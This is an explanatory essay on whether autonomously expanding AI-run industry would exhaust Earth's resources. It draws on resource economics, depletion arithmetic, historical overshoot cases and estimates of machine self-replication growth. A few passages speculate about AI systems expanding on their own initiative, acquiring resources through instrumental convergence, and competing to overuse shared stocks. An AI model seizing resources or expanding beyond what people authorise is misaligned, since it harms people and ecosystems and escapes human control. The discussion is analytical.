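# Would AI systems exhaust the Earth's resources as human expansion has, and could foresight restrain them?

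## What does it mean to exhaust a planet, and what would foresight have to do?

Human societies have grown by drawing on forests, fisheries, soils, ores and fuels, and by releasing their waste into air and water. Over the last 75 years, world energy demand rose sixfold and the world economy grew fourteenfold, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). If artificial intelligence (AI) systems came to control their own mines, power plants and factories, they too could expand, perhaps much faster than people did, but they might also predict the results far better. Economists, ecologists and researchers in AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm) have worked on parts of this question. Their answers depend on a few concepts that people tend to confuse in everyday speech.

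### Resources, sinks and limits

A renewable resource, such as the fish in a lake, regrows. It lasts as long as people take no more than grows back. An exhaustible resource does not regrow on any useful timescale. Petrol comes from oil that took millions of years to form, so every litre a driver burns leaves a litre less for everyone later. Metals are a partial exception because their atoms survive use, but copper, for example, ends up scattered through scrap and landfill. Exhausting an ore usually means that what remains is too thinly spread to be worth collecting.

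A sink is the environment's capacity to absorb waste. The air in a closed garage is a small sink, and a car left running there makes the air deadly long before its tank is empty. The atmosphere is a sink for carbon dioxide, and it took in about 41 billion tonnes from energy and other sources in 2025, according to the Energy Institute. Heat needs a sink too, because nearly all the energy anyone uses ends as waste heat, which the planet must radiate into space.

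The garage also illustrates a binding limit, which is the limit that stops growth first. The fuel is finite, but the air would run out first. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, an analysis of a fully automated economy, Binder (2026) expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, but he expects the climate effects of burning coal and natural gas to restrict their use before supply does. So a planner learns little from a large remaining stock of fuel if a sink is already close to full.

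Binding limits can also be ordinary and temporary. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and chip packaging as the bottlenecks on new data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. None of these is a shortage of something in the Earth's crust. The economists Jones and Tonetti build the general idea into a model of automation with "weak links", in which every task is essential. Even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite, because removing one bottleneck exposes the next.

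How much of a renewable resource can be harvested each year without shrinking the stock depends on how much stock is left. Suppose a lake has a carrying capacity of 1,000 fish, meaning that this is the largest population it can sustain indefinitely. In the simplest standard model, yearly regrowth equals r × N × (1 − N/K), where N is the number of fish, K is the carrying capacity and r is the growth rate the fish would have with unlimited room. Regrowth is low when few fish are left to breed and zero when the lake is full. If r is 0.4, it peaks at 100 fish a year when the lake is half full. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest the stock can replace year after year.

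If the owners now take 150 fish a year from a full lake, they can do so for thirteen years, but in the fourteenth fewer than 70 fish are left to catch. This is overshoot, which means using more than the environment can sustain, for a time, by running down a stock or filling a sink. Until the fourteenth year, the owners couldn't tell from their catch that they were depleting the stock, because the catch stayed at 150.

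Carrying capacity is better defined for fish than for people or machines, because technology can change how much people and machines need. Fertiliser raised the number of people that a hectare could feed, and a new kind of battery can remove the need for a scarce metal. There is no agreed carrying capacity for an industry run by AI. Whether it would exhaust a resource depends on how much each machine uses, how many machines there are and what they could use instead.

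### The arithmetic of doubling

Growth is exponential when a quantity rises by the same proportion in each period. Its doubling time, the time it takes to become twice as large, equals 0.69 divided by the continuous growth rate. Real examples span a wide range. World energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025, a pace that would double it in about 41 years. The stock of industrial robots grew by 9% to 5 million, as the International Federation of Robotics reported in IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which corresponds to a doubling in eight years. (The stock actually more than doubled in the last seven.)

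Most people find it hard to picture how exponential growth depletes a finite stock. For example, the owner of a deposit of 1,023 tonnes of ore might dig one tonne in the first year and double the amount each year after that.

| Year | Dug that year (tonnes) | Dug so far (tonnes) | Left in the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 16 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 64 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 128 | 255 | 75% |
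| 9 | 256 | 511 | 50% |
| 10 | 512 | 1,023 | 0% |

If the amount a mine digs doubles every year, each year's digging is about as large as all the earlier years' combined, so about half the ore is still there a year before it runs out. A deposit that lasts ten years is still 88% intact after seven. A second deposit of the same size would add one more year, and a deposit a thousand times as large would add about ten.

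If a stock would last L years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a continuous rate g, the stock runs out after ln(1 + g × L) / g years, where ln is the natural logarithm. A thousand-year supply lasts about 170 years if use grows by 1.7% a year, about 52 years at 9%, and between nine and ten years if use doubles annually.

Real mines seldom follow such a curve until they are exhausted, because costs rise, buyers switch to something else, and growth slows. But a deposit that did follow it would stay almost full for most of its life, so someone who watched only the remaining stock would get little warning. Restraint therefore has to rely on a forecast and begin while the resource still looks plentiful.

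### How far the world is from autonomous production

Autonomous production is industry in which AI systems and robots do all the work, including making more AI hardware and robots. This matters for growth because an ordinary factory can't make the workers it needs, while an autonomous industry could use its output to expand both its equipment and its workforce. Binder estimates that the physical output of such an industry could double roughly every year.

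Nothing of the kind exists. Automation of the mental work is furthest along. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, but he puts the production of autonomous robots at near zero. The 5 million robots counted by the International Federation of Robotics are industrial machines in factories that people build, staff and supply. *U.S. robotics industry saw double-digit growth in 2025, says IFR* (Hernández Dalas, 2026) gives the federation's figures as 1,220 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees in South Korea and 307 in the United States, or roughly one robot to eight workers and one to 33. Humanoid robots attract more attention, but Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) describes a widening gap between them and the practical machines already at work.

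Energy use gives a second measure of the distance. Data centres consumed about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts over the year. Much of this electricity was used for purposes other than AI. Jones (2026), in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, reports that the agency expects AI-focused centres to triple their use to 465 terawatt-hours by 2030, which implies about 155 in 2025. For the world as a whole, the news site Changemakr Asia cites the IEA's figure of 28,600 terawatt-hours of electricity, and the Energy Institute puts total energy supply, including fuels, at more than 600 exajoules.

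| 2025 | Energy over the year | Average rate | Share of world energy supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy supply | over 600 exajoules | 19 terawatts | 100% |
| World electricity use | 28,600 terawatt-hours | 3.3 terawatts | 17% |
| All data centres | 485 terawatt-hours | 55 gigawatts | 0.3% |
| AI-focused data centres | about 155 terawatt-hours | 18 gigawatts | 0.1% |

The shares in the last column are a little too low, because power stations lose much of their fuel's energy as heat. If plants with 40% efficiency supplied all the data centres, they would use fuel equal to about 0.7% of world energy supply. AI's share is also uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts if they all ran at full power, close to New York State's peak demand, but they do not always run that hard. The consultancy Gartner, which counts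 AI servers but not their cooling, forecasts a smaller share of data-centre electricity, roughly 20% in 2025 and 31% in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

On any of these counts AI is a minor user of the planet's energy today, but its use is growing fast. AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, the IEA found, even though the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. Greater efficiency brought more users and more energy-intensive applications, so total use still rose. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centres would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), slightly more than the 950 it had projected in the spring.

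Growing from 18 gigawatts to the 19 terawatts that the whole world now uses would be a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. That would take 17 years at the 2025 growth rate and 32 years at the pace the agency projects up to 2030. Neither number is a forecast, and the bottlenecks that Kauf lists are a good reason to doubt the faster one. Still, both make a share of 0.1% less reassuring than it seems.

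People still decide what gets built. Capital spending by the largest technology companies exceeded 400 billion dollars in 2025, and the IEA says that investors' expectations, planning rules and local objections all affect the pace of construction. AI systems that expand on their own initiative or restrain themselves are still hypothetical.

### Prediction, patience and valuing

In ordinary use, "foresight" covers at least three separate things. The first is the ability to predict the long-run consequences of one's actions. The second is patience, the weight an agent gives to later outcomes relative to earlier ones. The third is whether the agent values what would be lost. From here on, "foresight" refers only to the first.

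The standard way of writing down a planner's choice keeps them apart. The value of an action is the sum, over all future years t, of

δᵗ × (the probability of each outcome in year t, given the action) × (how much the planner values that outcome).

The probabilities represent the planner's predictions. Patience is the factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight given to each further year. Economists usually express it as a discount rate, the yearly rate at which they mark down later benefits and losses. The choice of rate matters greatly over long periods, so a loss of one million dollars a century from now counts as about 370,000 dollars today at a rate of 1%, but about 7,600 at 5%. The last term represents what the planner cares about, which neither prediction nor patience can determine.

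In the lake example, an owner who does not know how fish regrow might take 150 a year in good faith and discover the mistake in year fourteen. A better model of the lake would prevent this mistake. Another owner understands the lake perfectly but plans to leave in ten years and does not care what happens afterwards. Full catches last for thirteen years, so she can correctly predict that overfishing will not reduce her own catch. If she instead had a very low discount rate, she would probably protect the fish, because a permanent catch would be worth more to her than thirteen good years.

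Suppose, finally, that the lake also holds a rare newt with no market value, and that draining the lake for a solar farm would earn more than fishing it forever. An owner with perfect forecasts and unlimited patience, who values only income, would drain the lake even though she knows exactly what will happen to the newts, because losing them doesn't reduce her income.

Greater intelligence plainly improves prediction, but it is much less clear whether it would also make an agent more patient or lead it to value living things. Some philosophers hold that good enough reasoning would correct bad goals, and others see no such connection. In people, foresight, patience and concern for living things often occur together, since those who study the distant effects of pollution tend to be those who already care about them. This is weak evidence about a machine with a different origin.

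### What the answer depends on

The comparison with humanity assumes that human expansion exhausted its resources, and the historical record has cases for and against this. For AI systems, the first question is whether they can expand, because an industry that cannot grow needs no restraint. If it can grow quickly, the next question is which physical limit would constrain it first, and after how many doublings.

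Machines do not eat or breathe, so environmental damage that would kill people and wildlife might barely affect an automated industry, which would then have little self-interested reason to stop. AI systems could also have the power to expand without having a motive to do so. The main argument that they would have one is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, including resources.

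Foresight is needed as a restraint only if AI systems have a motive to consume resources in the first place. A single planner in charge of the whole Earth could act on its own forecasts. But several rivals sharing a common-pool resource, where each unit that one takes is lost to the others, may overuse it even if they all foresee its collapse. In an interview with the research group Forethought, Binder discusses why competition makes such restraint unstable. Researchers can already test for restraint by giving present-day AI models a simulated fishery to share and counting how many fish they leave.

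## Did human expansion exhaust its resources, and when did foresight stop it?

People have exhausted very few minerals. They have done far more damage to living resources, such as fish and forests, and to sinks, the natural systems that absorb waste. The best-known overall measure of that damage is a set of nine planetary boundaries, which Earth scientists first proposed in 2009.

### Seven boundaries out of nine

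Each boundary is a limit on something measurable, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Scientists expect the risk of the Earth leaving its stable pre-industrial conditions to rise beyond that limit. The *Planetary Health Check* (2026), a yearly assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, finds that humanity has crossed seven of the nine boundaries.

*Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (We Don't Have Time, 2026) lists the seven that have been crossed: climate change, the condition of the living world, land use, fresh water, the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus (mostly from fertiliser), synthetic substances such as plastics, and ocean acidity. All seven are at their worst recorded levels. The other two, the ozone layer and airborne particles, are still within their limits and are the only ones that improved over the past decade. Climate, the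 living world, nutrient flows and synthetic substances have reached the high-risk zone, according to *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026).

The air held 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before the industrial revolution, and many scientists regard 350 as a safe limit. The concentration passed that limit in 1987 and has now reached 426, according to *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them* (Thompson, 2026). Thompson quotes the Earth scientist Katherine Richardson, who compares a crossed boundary to high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but does not guarantee one. Crossing seven boundaries therefore raises the risk of collapse, but the count can't be used to predict when collapse would happen.

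The nine boundaries track sinks and renewable resources, not stocks of ore or fuel. Some of these sinks and resources may be getting weaker. Forests and soils absorb part of the carbon dioxide that people emit, but heat, drought and fire can make them release more than they absorb. The scientists behind the assessment ask whether current models overestimate how much forests and soils will continue to absorb.

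### The Limits to Growth

Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) raised a different fear in *The Limits to Growth*, which projected that the world economy would run short of raw materials. They worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and officials. Their computer model, World3, linked population, food, industry, pollution and exhaustible resources.

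In the standard run, which assumed no major change in the way the world worked, about 95% of the resources present in 1900 remained in 1970. Exponential growth then used them up quickly. As mines ran down, industry had to spend more of its capital on obtaining raw materials, until too little was left to replace worn-out machines. Industry shrank, farming declined with it because farms depended on its fertiliser and energy, and population fell last.

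The team then relaxed one limit after another. With twice the resources, pollution ended growth. Adding nuclear energy and recycling did not help, because pollution still rose. When the team also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, the simulated world ran out of farmland. Even when the team added higher crop yields and perfect birth control, growth stopped before 2100. The simulated world avoided collapse only when people deliberately limited both population and industry.

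The World3 model overshoots because of delays. A pollutant can take years to harm anyone, and a population keeps growing for decades after couples start having fewer children. Meadows and colleagues compare this to driving blindfolded on a passenger's instructions, where a delay between seeing and steering that is harmless at walking pace becomes disastrous at high speed.

*The Limits to Growth* states that none of its runs was a prediction and that their exact timing meant nothing, but it concludes "with some confidence" that growth would stop within a century if nothing changed. Turner (2008) points out in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* that the book did not forecast a collapse before 2000, although many people remember it as a failed forecast of one. He compared the runs with later data and found that the world was following the standard run.

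Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, repeated the test using the model's 2004 version and data up to about 2019. She compared ten variables, such as birth rates and food per person, with four scenarios and counted how often each scenario came closest to the data.

| Scenario | What it assumes | How it ends | Closest fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Past trends continue | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
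| Business as usual, doubled resources | Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Doubled resources and exceptionally fast technical progress | Decline because technology gets too costly, no collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | The same technology, plus small families and a limit on industry | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

Herrington counted ties for every scenario involved, and two variables fitted none of the scenarios. She considers the close overall fit a testament to the model. But, as she acknowledges, the two best-fitting scenarios barely differ before 2020, so she could not tell from her data whether to expect a collapse or a mild decline. A model can also track the rising part of a curve for decades and be wrong about the peak. In both scenarios, growth stops within about a decade of her study. World energy supply was still growing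 in 2025, so the real test of the model is only now beginning.

Critics doubt that a model like World3 can forecast so far ahead. *Sustainability Risks under Lotka-Volterra Dynamics* (2025) notes that World3 is sensitive to small changes in its parameters and starting values. According to *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026), World3's defenders reply that most runs end in collapse whatever the assumptions. That agreement is weaker evidence if all the runs share the same mistake.

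World3 has no prices, and the economist Robert Solow objected in 1973 that scarcity would raise prices and so push people towards substitutes. Herrington answers that taxes and prices still do not reflect the damage from pollution. Both have a point, because a mine owner charges for copper, but no one pays to use the atmosphere unless a government requires it. Jørgen Randers, one of the book's four authors, later accepted that fossil fuels had turned out to be more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and he came to expect pollution to stop growth first.

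### Ores and fuels that did not run out

Forecasts of mineral exhaustion have a poor record. Crawford's *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw* collects many of them. In 1909 the United States Geological Survey expected American oil production to reach zero by about 1935, and it repeated that forecast for almost twenty years. Production reached a record 4.8 billion barrels in 2024. In 1924 a prominent geologist predicted that the world's copper would last "hardly a score of years".

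Most of these forecasts divided known reserves by yearly use. A reserve, however, includes only the deposits that people have found and can mine at a profit today. When a shortage approaches, the price rises, and companies look for new deposits, work poorer ones and develop substitutes. Copper ore contained 12% metal or more in the eighteenth century and less than 1% by the end of the twentieth. Miners now move 16 times as much stone for each tonne of copper as they did in 1900, yet the price has stayed roughly flat, because extraction has become about 16 times as efficient. (The extra stone still has to go somewhere, which is a burden on sinks.)

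Acting on a bad forecast can be expensive. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie and a partner once dug a pool for 100,000 barrels of oil, planning to sell it at ten dollars a barrel when the wells ran dry. They gave up after thousands of barrels had leaked away. They were patient and had a financial motive to save the oil, but they were wrong that the wells would soon run dry.

The best-known test of the two views was a bet. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon let the biologist Paul Ehrlich choose any raw materials he expected to become scarcer. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay the difference if the bundle's inflation-adjusted price had risen by 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price had fallen. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

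Simon was partly lucky to win his bet with Ehrlich. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet over every ten-year period since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 60% of them. Metal prices swing with wars and recessions, so their change over a decade is a poor measure of scarcity. The bet also covered only traded goods. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed another bet, on fifteen trends that included global temperature and carbon dioxide, but Simon declined it.

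A more ambitious claim is that rich economies can now grow while using less material. *More from Less* (McAfee, 2019) shows that American use of many metals, as well as timber and fertiliser, has fallen from its peak while the economy grew. In *The material footprint of nations* (2015), Wiedmann and colleagues object that such figures leave out the ore, fuel and crops that other countries use to make a rich country's imports. Once they included these, much of the apparent saving disappeared. Across countries, a 10% larger economy went with a 6% larger material footprint.

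That is still less than proportional, and there are exceptions for carbon, since several European countries have cut emissions even with imports included. But a saving in one country helps the planet only if it isn't outweighed by increases elsewhere, and the world's total extraction of materials rose from about 30 billion tonnes in 1970 to more than 100 billion in 2024, according to the United Nations Environment Programme. ICREA's *50 years after the Limits to Growth report* summarises a review in *The Lancet Planetary Health*. The review concludes that continuous growth is incompatible with planetary wellbeing, though it finds that a fraction of today's output could give everyone a decent standard of living.

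### Cod, whales and the palms of Rapa Nui

Crawford concedes that people exhausted some resources. His examples are all living things: large animals that prehistoric hunters wiped out, and silphium, a plant the Romans used up. Modern cases are similar.

The northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador supported a fishery for centuries. The catch peaked in 1968 at about 800,000 tonnes, most of it taken by foreign trawlers. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, which let a single government decide how much of the stock to catch.

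At first the government did not know how small the stock was. Its scientists relied partly on the catch rates of commercial trawlers, which stayed high because the remaining fish gathered in dense groups and the crews knew how to find them. Inshore fishermen with small boats reported that they were catching less, but officials gave this little weight. By 1989 the scientists had realised that they had badly overestimated the stock. Under their usual rule, the safe catch was now 125,000 tonnes. The government allowed 235,000, because a deeper cut would have closed fish plants and put thousands of people out of work.

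In July 1992 Canada had to close its northern cod fishery, and about 30,000 people lost their jobs. *Signatures of the collapse and incipient recovery of an overexploited marine ecosystem* attributes the collapse to decades of overfishing and a long spell of cold water. Better prediction could have saved the cod in the early 1980s. After 1989 the main problem was that ministers prioritized the next few years, even though they had been warned and had the legal power to act.

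The stock's total weight had fallen to 9,800 tonnes in 1995 and rose to 481,300 tonnes by 2016, according to *Current freezing and thawing scenarios employed by North Atlantic fisheries*. In 2019 the breeding fish were still at less than half the level below which Canada then considered the stock in danger. Canada reopened the commercial fishery only in 2024, after 32 years, and limited the catch to 18,000 tonnes.

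Other stocks recovered far better. Norwegian spring-spawning herring fell from over 14 million tonnes in 1956 to under 0.1 million in 1972, and *Stock collapse and its effect on species interactions* describes it as one of the world's largest herring stocks today. Overfishing is therefore often reversible, but no one could have known in advance which of the two stocks would recover quickly.

Industrial whalers killed nearly 3 million whales in the twentieth century, and the Antarctic blue whale population fell from about 239,000 to a few hundred. Whaling nations had set up the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to prevent such depletion, but it could not bind its members, because any of them could exempt itself from a quota by objecting to it. The Commission also counted catches in "blue whale units", in which one blue whale equalled two fin whales or six sei whales, so a fleet could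 fill its quota with whatever it found, including the rarest species.

In 1963 three outside population experts told the Commission that blue and humpback whales needed complete protection. Both species received formal protection within a few years, but the Soviet Union secretly killed almost 180,000 whales, many of them from protected species. Whalers also had little reason to wait, since whale populations grow by only a few per cent a year and a company could often earn more by catching the whales and investing the money.

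Most of the killing of whales came after kerosene replaced whale oil in lamps in the nineteenth century, although people often cite that change as a triumph of substitution. Steamships and explosive harpoons let whalers catch faster species, and manufacturers found new uses for the oil in margarine and soap. A substitute protects a species only if no one develops another use for that species. Meadows and colleagues expected whaling to end with the extinction of both the whales and the whalers unless people imposed a limit. The International Whaling Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and some populations have recovered strongly since, although others remain small.

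The story of Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is more famous than either of these and much less certain. In *Collapse* (2005), Jared Diamond describes a society of perhaps 15,000 people or more who cut down their palm forest, ran out of food and fell into war before Europeans arrived in 1722. The forest did disappear, but archaeologists dispute the rest. Hunt and Lipo argue that rats that arrived with the first settlers ate the palm nuts and kept the forest from regrowing. Davis and colleagues (2024) used satellite images to map the stone-covered gardens where islanders grew sweet potatoes, and found far fewer than earlier surveys had. They estimate that the island could feed about 3,000 people, roughly the number that early European visitors reported.

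In the same year, Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950 (*Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*). After a population crash, the survivors' descendants share more of their DNA, and the researchers found no sign of such a crash in the 1600s. In their reconstruction, a small founding group grew steadily until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders took about a third of the people and epidemics killed many of the rest.

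So the islanders lost a renewable resource and adapted to life without it. It is hard to say whether they lacked foresight. Because the forest took centuries to disappear, few people would have seen much change in a lifetime. They also could hardly have stopped the rats.

### Why a warning worked for ozone

The ozone layer is the clearest case of foresight stopping the damage. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before researchers had settled what was causing the loss.

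The first version only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it repeatedly as the evidence improved, and eventually every country joined. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026) credits the agreement with the ozone layer's current recovery. United Nations scientists expect ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

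The negotiators had advantages unrelated to better forecasting. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest could sell the replacements. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with non-members, which removed most of the benefit of staying out, and a fund paid for poorer countries to switch. Voters in the countries that produced the gases were also at risk, because more ultraviolet light means more skin cancer.

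Scientists gave a comparable warning about climate change. In 1979, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 °C. Later research narrowed that range but did not overturn it. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, when the carbon dioxide concentration was about 356 parts per million. It has since risen by 70 parts per million, and Thompson reports that the United Nations now accepts that warming will pass the 1.5 °C goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement.

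Fossil fuels still provide most of the world's energy, so replacing them costs far more than replacing a refrigerant. Much of the harm comes decades after the emissions and falls on other countries. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target and has no penalty for missing it. People have had adequate predictions of climate change for more than forty years, but have lacked the patience to act on them and the power to bind each other to cuts. Cheap solar panels and batteries may reduce emissions more than the treaties do, because they make restraint less of a sacrifice.

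### Fewer children

The largest restraint on human expansion was a slowdown in population growth, which none of this caused. In 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot noticed that the human population had been growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. They extended the curve and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) revisits that forecast with modern data. The actual population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion.

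World population growth peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. Women had about five children each on average then and have slightly more than two today. Parents chose smaller families as more of their children survived, girls stayed in school longer, people moved to cities and contraception became available. Famine did not cause the slowdown, since death rates also fell. United Nations demographers expect the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

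Few of those parents were trying to protect the planet. China's one-child policy is the main case in which long-range forecasting played a part. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh, in *Just One Child* (2008), traces it partly to a missile scientist, Song Jian, who had encountered Club of Rome-style modelling in Europe. But China's fertility rate had already fallen from nearly six children per woman to fewer than three in the decade before the policy began in 1980. The state used forced abortions and sterilisations to speed up a decline that was well under way.

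Energy use per person has risen even as people have had fewer children. Since 1950 the population has grown a little more than threefold and energy demand sixfold, so the average person now uses nearly twice as much.

### From people to machines

Two things that have slowed human expansion would not slow autonomous production in the same way. People reproduce slowly. A newborn needs about fifteen years to become a possible parent and longer to become a skilled worker, so the size of the workforce is almost fixed for years at a time, however much companies spend. People can also be content with two children or none, whereas the number of robots would depend on whether their owners, or the AI systems in charge, saw a benefit in building more.

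Meadows and colleagues tested something close to this in one run of World3, where they held the population constant from 1975 but left industrial capital free to grow. Income, food and services per person rose very quickly until the depletion of exhaustible resources ended the growth. The run has the same weaknesses as the rest of the model, including its pessimism about resources. Still, it illustrates that a stable population does not by itself limit an economy that keeps adding machines.

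AI systems should also be able to find substitutes for scarce resources, and might do it better than people, since finding ores and designing materials are research problems. They could also have noticed sooner that the trawlers' catch rates were misleading. Neither ability would have changed the Canadian government's decision in 1989 or given the Whaling Commission more authority over its members. Competition for a shared stock could hinder AI systems as it did whalers.

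Natural delays would also apply to AI expansion, and they become more dangerous as growth speeds up. Northern cod take at least five years to mature. In that time, an industry growing at 1.7% a year becomes 9% larger, while one that doubles every year, the pace Binder considers possible for autonomous production, becomes 32 times as large.

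## How fast could machines that build machines expand?

Many extra machines would stand idle today because the human workforce grows slowly. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of output and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. If production were autonomous, owners could use nearly all output for expansion, and growth would depend on how quickly the equipment could copy itself.

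Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how fast machines that build machines could expand. He assumes full automation and calculates how fast growth could then be, which is different from predicting that it will happen. A writer who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder remarked that his work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder accepts that economists who forecast slow growth may be right if full automation never arrives.

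### An economy with two industries

In a hypothetical economy, 90 identical machines work either in steel mills or in machine shops. In a year, a machine in a mill makes 15 tonnes of steel, and a machine in a shop builds three new machines, each from 10 tonnes of steel. With 60 machines in the mills and 30 in the shops, the mills make 900 tonnes, just enough for the shops to build 90 machines. The economy can therefore build a copy of itself in a year, which is a growth rate of 1.0 per year. If every new machine starts work as soon as it leaves the shop, the number of machines doubles in 0.69 years, or about eight months.

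No other split is faster. With 45 machines on each side, the shops could build 135 machines but would have enough steel for only 67. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the best split for any number of industries. The von Neumann growth rate is the highest rate at which all of them can grow together if nobody consumes any of the output. To find it, one looks for a growth rate g that satisfies

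x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

where x lists the yearly output of every industry. A·x is the material that the industries use up, D·x replaces equipment that wears out, and B·x is the equipment they need in order to produce x. Only one value of g lets every industry produce a positive amount, and that value is the von Neumann rate.

The example assumes that no machines wear out. If a tenth of them wore out each year, g would fall from 1.0 to 0.9. If none wore out but the owners used half of the new ones for something other than building machines, g would fall to 0.5.

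The effect of an improvement also depends on where it happens. Doubling the speed of the steel mills would raise g to 1.5, but doubling the speed of the machine shops would raise it only to 1.2, because steelmaking uses two-thirds of the machines. In the real economy, power generation is similar to steelmaking in this example, since it needs a great deal of equipment and every other industry depends on it.

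### When some jobs still need people

If every machine needs a human operator and only 90 people can do the job, the ninety-first machine adds nothing and growth stops. Robots that did 95% of the work would only delay this, but Binder points out that the delay could be long. People could all move to the one task in 20 that still needed them, and the economy could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers again. He expects that someone would have automated the remaining tasks by then.

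Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, had already made a more general version of this calculation. If AI does all but a fraction f of tasks, and does them in practically unlimited amounts, output rises by a factor of

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that describes how badly a shortage of one task holds up the others. The further ρ is below zero, the worse the hold-up. If people still had to do a tenth of all tasks and ρ were −1, which is within the range that economists have measured for labour and equipment, output would rise 100-fold. If no task could make up for another at all, it would rise tenfold. Binder's 20-fold figure is this strictest case, with f equal to one-twentieth.

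The weak point is the assumption that AI could do unlimited amounts of its share of the work. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. They also acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of f, and that the increase could take a long time. A tenfold increase over ten years is about 26% growth a year, below the 30% they count as explosive.

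### How fast American industry could copy itself

Binder applied von Neumann's method to a real economy using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the approach in the 1930s. His 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was off by a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables describe 402 industries in 2017, and the calculation covers the 398 whose products and industry codes match. Binder added data on the equipment each industry uses and how fast it wears out.

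He then replaced the workers with robots and AI. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a robot body costs $30,000. If it worked around the clock in place of people who earn $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in about six weeks. Computing costs less per worker replaced, because $425,000 worth of data centre could replace more than a hundred workers. The computing figure assumes that an AI system needs about as much computation as a human brain, and plausible estimates of how much the brain performs span a factor of 10,000.

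With these inputs, the economy doubles in about a year, but the exact figure depends on Binder's other assumptions. Each of the last three rows adds one assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumptions | Growth rate (per year) | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants keep their present hours | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| Robots and computing at estimated cost, present hours | 0.56 | 1.2 |
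| Robots and computing at ten times that cost, present hours | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| Estimated cost, plants run day and night | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Also costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Also time to build and deliver equipment | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| Also some output for people to consume | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The cost of robots hardly affects the growth rate unless Binder's estimate is badly wrong. Consumption matters much more, and how much people would choose to consume can't be predicted from a table of industrial purchases. In an economy growing at these speeds, machinery would rise from about 1% of output today to 17%, and construction from 5% to nearly 20%.

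The American result isn't unusual among rich countries. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for others, using coarser data, and got 0.39 a year for Germany and 0.68 for France. The United States falls between them at 0.54.

Giving up fossil fuels has a larger effect. In an economy with plants that run day and night and no construction delays, the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and batteries, so the doubling time rises from under eleven months to about a year and a half. Binder expects a doubling time closer to two years than one in practice. The solar growth rate is probably still too high, because it includes only four hours of battery storage. A reader commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that this is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

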